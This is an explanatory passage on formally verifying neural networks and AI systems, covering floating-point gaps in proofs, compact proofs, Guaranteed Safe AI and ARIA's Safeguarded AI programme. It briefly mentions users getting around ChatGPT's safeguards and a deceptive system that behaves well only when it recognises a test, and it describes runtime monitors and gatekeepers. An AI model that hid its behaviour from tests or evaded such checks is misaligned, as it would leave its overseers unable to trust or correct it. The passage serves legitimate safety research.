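Many network verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but evaluates to 0 in single precision because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The order of operations also matters, since the result is 1 if the computer subtracts first.

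A network can compute ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, which equals x over the real numbers when x is between −1 and 1. A complete verifier can therefore prove that the output is 1 when x = 1, but in single precision the network returns 0. The proof is valid for the mathematical function but wrong for the deployed program, as with the absolute value of −2³¹. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that exploit such errors to violate properties that complete verifiers had proved.

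Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the same software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

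A verifier can restore soundness by widening its bounds to cover every possible rounding error, as the competition tool PyRAT does on ordinary processors. The wider bounds cause more false rejections, and they must account for the order in which the deployed hardware adds numbers. Another solution is a quantized network, which works with integers and so avoids floating-point errors.

### Replacing a network with a simpler program

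Ordinary verifiers can handle some learned programs if a developer first converts them into a suitable form. For example, if a network decides when a vehicle should brake, the developer can record its decisions in many situations and fit a decision tree to them, with rules such as "if the distance is under 30 metres and the speed is over 10 metres per second, brake". An SMT solver can check each path through a small tree.

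The resulting certificate applies only to the tree. Even if the tree and the network agree in 99.9% of a million test situations, the remaining thousand may be exactly those in which the network fails to brake. If the tree performs well enough, the simplest solution is to deploy it instead of the network.

Otherwise, someone has to prove how far the controller's output can differ from a simpler model's. If the difference is never more than δ, and the simpler model's output stays at least δ inside the permitted range, then the controller's output stays within the range too. One of the competition's benchmarks tests the first condition for a network of 203,000 parameters that steers a taxiing aircraft. Each of its 60 tasks is to determine whether the network's output stays within a given distance of a linear formula in one region. Nine tools settled all 60, with 59 proofs and one counterexample,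 so this approach already works for small controllers.

Some systems learn by searching for a short program that fits a set of examples. The result is ordinary code, but the examples are a weak specification. Given the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), the search may return x² or x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Both fit all three pairs, but for x = 4 they return 16 and 22. A verifier can prove that either program fits the examples, but showing which one is correct requires a more general specification.

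Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a restricted kind of transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to each sequence of words. A separate test compares the automaton with the transformer, and if the transformer passes, its users can reason about the automaton instead. Because the test treats the transformer as a black box, it can't rule out rare inputs on which the two differ.

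*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in the language model GPT-2 with a small symbolic program and proves several properties of the result for 1,280 prompts. The proofs also cover continuous changes to the model's internal values, which running the prompts would not. The paper states that it does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

### Compact Proofs

A local robustness proof covers inputs near a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how accurate a model is over all its inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of inputs.

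The method combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a proof that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The simplest such program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impossible for larger models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁰ sequences of just four words.

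To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models find the largest number. A model divides its attention among the four numbers, and a number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The model then mostly copies the numbers it attends to. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 3.4 parts of the attention and the three 49s get 3 parts in total, so the model outputs 50 by a narrow margin.

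A proof can use this explanation to consider far fewer cases. For example, one set of proofs deals only with sequences of at most three different numbers and derives a bound for all the others. The average results were:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | At least 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's parts separately | About 34 million | At least 95.3% |
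| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | At least 70.2% |

The bounds get weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. Gross and colleagues found no pattern in these, so the proof must assume that they combine in the worst way. In that worst case, they can change the answer on close inputs such as 50 against three 49s, although the real model usually gets these right. The effect grows as a model gains more components. For two of the variants, the proof showed only that accuracy was at least 0.0003%.

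*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations of a model, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. A weak bound is still informative for that purpose. The result is discouraging for certifying large models. The transformers had one layer, no other kind of component and a trivial specification, yet the useful proofs that took the least compute gave bounds that were loose by almost 30 percentage points.

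Some formal methods researchers have concluded that the learned part of an AI system is the wrong thing to verify. They would rather verify the software around it, such as the programs that control remote access to a server, or let an AI system act only through code that the system has proved correct against a human-approved specification. This seems the better use of effort at present, because proofs about ordinary code now run to millions of lines, while nobody has proved a useful property of a frontier language model's behaviour on all inputs. However, a verified interface limits only what the model can do through that interface. If the model gives a person advice, the harm may depend on what the person does with it.

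### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the effects on the world in the proof. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

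The guarantee may be a proof that the system always complies or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The weakest version is an estimate that is certain to become correct only with unlimited computation.

They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are weak evidence about the next million if other drivers start to behave differently around it. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

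The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars showed that the program followed its design, but did not cover the physical landing. Critics think that the most serious threats are far harder to model. They say that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Part of this criticism does not apply to every safeguard. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses a list of known pathogens requires no model of the body, although the machine would not stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

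*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be sound without being exact. Suppose a heater must never take a room above 50 degrees, the room is at 44, and the heater actually adds 2 degrees a minute. A cautious model might only bound the rate between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. The verifier can then approve two minutes of heating, because 44 + 2 × 3 = 50. It rejects three minutes, which would also have been safe, so the model's imprecision causes a false rejection but no danger.

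The guarantee fails if the heater can add 4 degrees a minute, because the room then reaches 52 after two minutes. For such cases, the reply recommends a monitor that compares predictions with measurements. After one minute the room is at 48, outside the predicted range of 45 to 47, so the monitor switches to a simple backup controller that turns the heater off. In a related design, the verifier only has to show that the backup can still recover the system over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving safety far into the future.

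This is a good answer for heaters, power grids and vehicles, where engineers know the physics fairly well and can usually intervene in time. It is much less convincing for engineered viruses or mass persuasion. A model broad enough to be sound in those areas might reject almost every useful action, and the damage might be irreversible by the time a monitor detected an error. No one can prove that a world model is sound. The evidence for it comes from observation, so tests remain necessary.

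### The revised aims of Safeguarded AI

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aims in 2024 were to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

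In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Ammann, gives two reasons for revising these aims. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million reserved for fine-tuning models into tools for modelling and verification. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It will build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve.

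For these systems, the programme is interested in neural certificates, which are networks trained to serve as evidence for a proof. An example is a learned Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its target state, the system is stable. A verifier must prove that the number keeps falling.

The 2026 competition included 80 tasks of this kind for a simulated drone, and two tools settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the benchmark represents the drone's motion with another small network, trained to approximate the physics. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only if that approximation is accurate enough.
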